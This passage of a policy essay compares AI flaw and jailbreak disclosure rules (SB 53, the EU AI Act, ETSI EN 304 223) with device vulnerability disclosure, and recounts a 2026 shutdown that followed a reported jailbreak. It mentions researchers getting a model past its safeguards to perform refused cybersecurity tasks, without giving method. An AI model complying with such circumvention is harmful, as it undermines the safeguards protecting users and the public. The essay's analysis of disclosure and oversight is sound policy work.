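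*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also used a broad definition of a flaw and found that reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. A follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and anyone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

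Their answer is a single form that can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. CERT/CC, MITRE and several AI developers helped shape it. The finder decides who receives the report, and using the system is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues call AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software. That is a fair description of coordination, but large AI developers had reporting channels within a few years of launching their products, while many camera makers still have none.

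Other proposals borrow directly from software security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates, centres that forward reports to every affected organisation, and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

The law now requires only fragments of this:

- In California, the report that accompanies a new frontier model must include a way for people to contact the developer. The state must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents to it. SB 53 does not require the developer to answer, and its whistleblower rules protect employees, not outside researchers.
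- In the EU, the AI Act makes developers report serious incidents to authorities. The code of practice lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties among possible ways to monitor a model after release.
- The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to many products that contain AI. From December 2027 the camera company will need a disclosure policy for its new feature, and it will have to deal with the sheet-of-paper trick if that counts as a vulnerability. A chatbot that people use only through a website will generally fall outside that Act.
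- China has required providers of public generative AI services since August 2023 to offer a channel for complaints and reports, and to publish how and when they will respond. This is surprisingly close to the UK's rule for consumer devices, but its main target is objectionable content.

An American researcher who finds a reliable jailbreak still depends mostly on the developer's goodwill, as someone who found a software flaw did in 2000.

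### The UK's AI security code repeats the device path

The third line of development closely follows the history of EN 303 645. On 31 January 2025, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) set out thirteen voluntary principles. Ministers intended from the start to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard, a plan that 80% of respondents to an earlier consultation had supported.

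| Step | Consumer devices | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| UK voluntary code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| ETSI test specification | 2021 | In development in early 2026 |
| UK duties based on the code | April 2024 | None so far |

ETSI took less than eleven months to turn the British AI code into a European standard, compared with twenty months for the device code. The resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, has nearly the same text as the British code, and both are free to download.

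One sentence still covers vulnerability disclosure: developers and system operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". A system operator is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, so both the camera company and the company that made the model would need a policy. Booth and Woolslayer acknowledge in *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that HackerOne had pressed for disclosure programmes during the consultation.

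This requirement is weaker than the one for a smart plug. EN 303 645 requires manufacturers to publish contact information and two timelines, while EN 304 223 does not specify what the policy must contain. It also does not define "vulnerability", so a company could publish a clear policy that excludes jailbreaks. Its references do not include ISO/IEC 29147. An assessor can check that a policy exists, but "clear and accessible" is open to interpretation, and the future test specification will have to define it.

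ETSI went beyond the device standard in recognising that some AI security problems have no fix. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the operators, who must tell their users. Developers must provide patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot. If the model maker in the sheet-of-paper case could only reduce the problem, it would have to warn the camera company, which would have to warn owners not to rely on the alerts.

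All of this remains voluntary. The Estonian standards catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity. The British government is trying to persuade companies to adopt the standard and plans to update its own code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

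A legislature in Britain or elsewhere could still adopt it later. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that Australia made security standards based on EN 303 645 compulsory for smart devices on 4 March 2026. Australian agencies also belong to ETSI. The UK took five and a half years to turn its code for devices into legal duties. If it took as long over AI, the first duties would begin in mid-2030.

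### An American framework that is voluntary in name

The US federal government has taken a different approach, which is not based on a published standard. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

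Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was responding to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

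Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, who co-edited ISO/IEC 29147, told the Wall Street Journal that the model's information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. A White House official said anonymously that export controls had been a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

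The government lifted the controls after nineteen days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials approved.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress. Lee reached the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

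The critics have a strong case, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight will not treat the next request as optional. But their case rests on two episodes in one summer, and even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits, which would let a president favour one company over another. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) similarly criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

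The episode could also discourage disclosure. If a jailbreak report can lead to a shutdown within hours, before the developer has time to respond, developers have less reason to invite such reports. Competitors would also have more reason to submit them. Experts raised a milder version of this concern in their 2023 letter about the Cyber Resilience Act.

### How well the device story fits

In both vulnerability disclosure and AI safety, companies worked out a practice, others wrote it down, and legislators came later. AI has gone through this sequence much more quickly, with two years between the first safety frameworks and SB 53, compared with eighteen between the first etiquette for vulnerability finders in 2000 and the UK's device code.

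Legislators have again written only small, checkable parts of voluntary practice into law. California abandoned a stricter bill and passed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, much as the UK made three of its thirteen device guidelines mandatory. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 goes further than the UK's device rules by allowing penalties for large developers that ignore their own published frameworks.

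The comparison is weaker for repairs. The camera company's engineers could test their repair and confirm that the flaw was gone, but a model has no single faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain it or add a filter, and a reworded version of the same request may still work. Cattell and colleagues add that models behind an online service can change without users noticing, so a finder may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the model answered differently that day. The EU's duty to remediate "without delay" would be hard to apply to a problem that developers can make rarer but not eliminate.

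Hundreds of companies make connected devices, but only a handful build frontier models, so officials can read every safety framework and question the company that wrote it. But a safety framework needs approval only from the company it is supposed to restrain, while ISO/IEC 29147 needed approval from national standards bodies. The small number of frontier developers matters less for flaw reports, because hundreds of smaller companies sell products built on AI, and their disclosure policies look much like those of device makers.

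AI also lacks an international standard as mature as ISO/IEC 29147, from which the UK was able to take individual clauses. EN 304 223 is a year old and covers only security. There is no equivalent standard for safety frameworks, which is partly why SB 53 leaves companies to write their own frameworks. ETSI and ISO are working on standards for reporting AI flaws, according to Longpre and colleagues, but people in the field do not yet agree on how to classify those flaws.

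Finally, nobody has settled how to measure success. The number of safety frameworks would be an even weaker measure than the number of device makers' disclosure policies, because the law requires every large developer to have a framework. The catastrophes that the frameworks address should be very rare even if the frameworks do nothing, so a year without one is little evidence that they work. Incident reports might help, but a rise in reports could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest.

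### Whether to legislate now or wait

People who want binding rules soon can point to the UK's voluntary code, under which device makers changed too slowly to satisfy ministers. Piao and colleagues suggest that AI companies are also behind, since their policies addressed AI flaws only after researchers had studied them and incidents had occurred. AI models also change much faster than cameras, so waiting until 2030 would span several generations of products.

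The Fable 5 shutdown gave this side another argument, because it showed that the government can exert control before legislation passes. The Atlantic Council and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to pass a law with a public process for restricting a model, and the Center for American Progress would add access to the courts. Even some companies now share this view. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the new vetting system left some in the industry wishing for the regulation of the Biden years.

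Opponents of early rules have two worries, and one is cost and confusion. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it called a "patchwork" of state AI laws and told his advisers to seek a federal law that would override them (DWT, 2025). This objection is weaker for safety frameworks, because the three state laws are similar and apply to very large companies. It would be stronger if fifty states each wrote their own rules for AI flaw reports, which would burden small companies too.

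The other worry is that legislators will lock in a practice before it is mature. If a law passed in 2024 had required Cattell's disclosure process, it would have imposed a process that its own author called untested. Legislators can be slow to correct the text afterwards; the UK's device rules still cite a superseded edition of EN 303 645. Badly designed duties could also overwhelm the people who read reports, as AI-generated vulnerability reports have already done to some open-source projects.

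Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to avoid this problem by starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. The law requires a developer to have a safety framework but lets it decide most of the content and revise it as testing methods improve. The developer can also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
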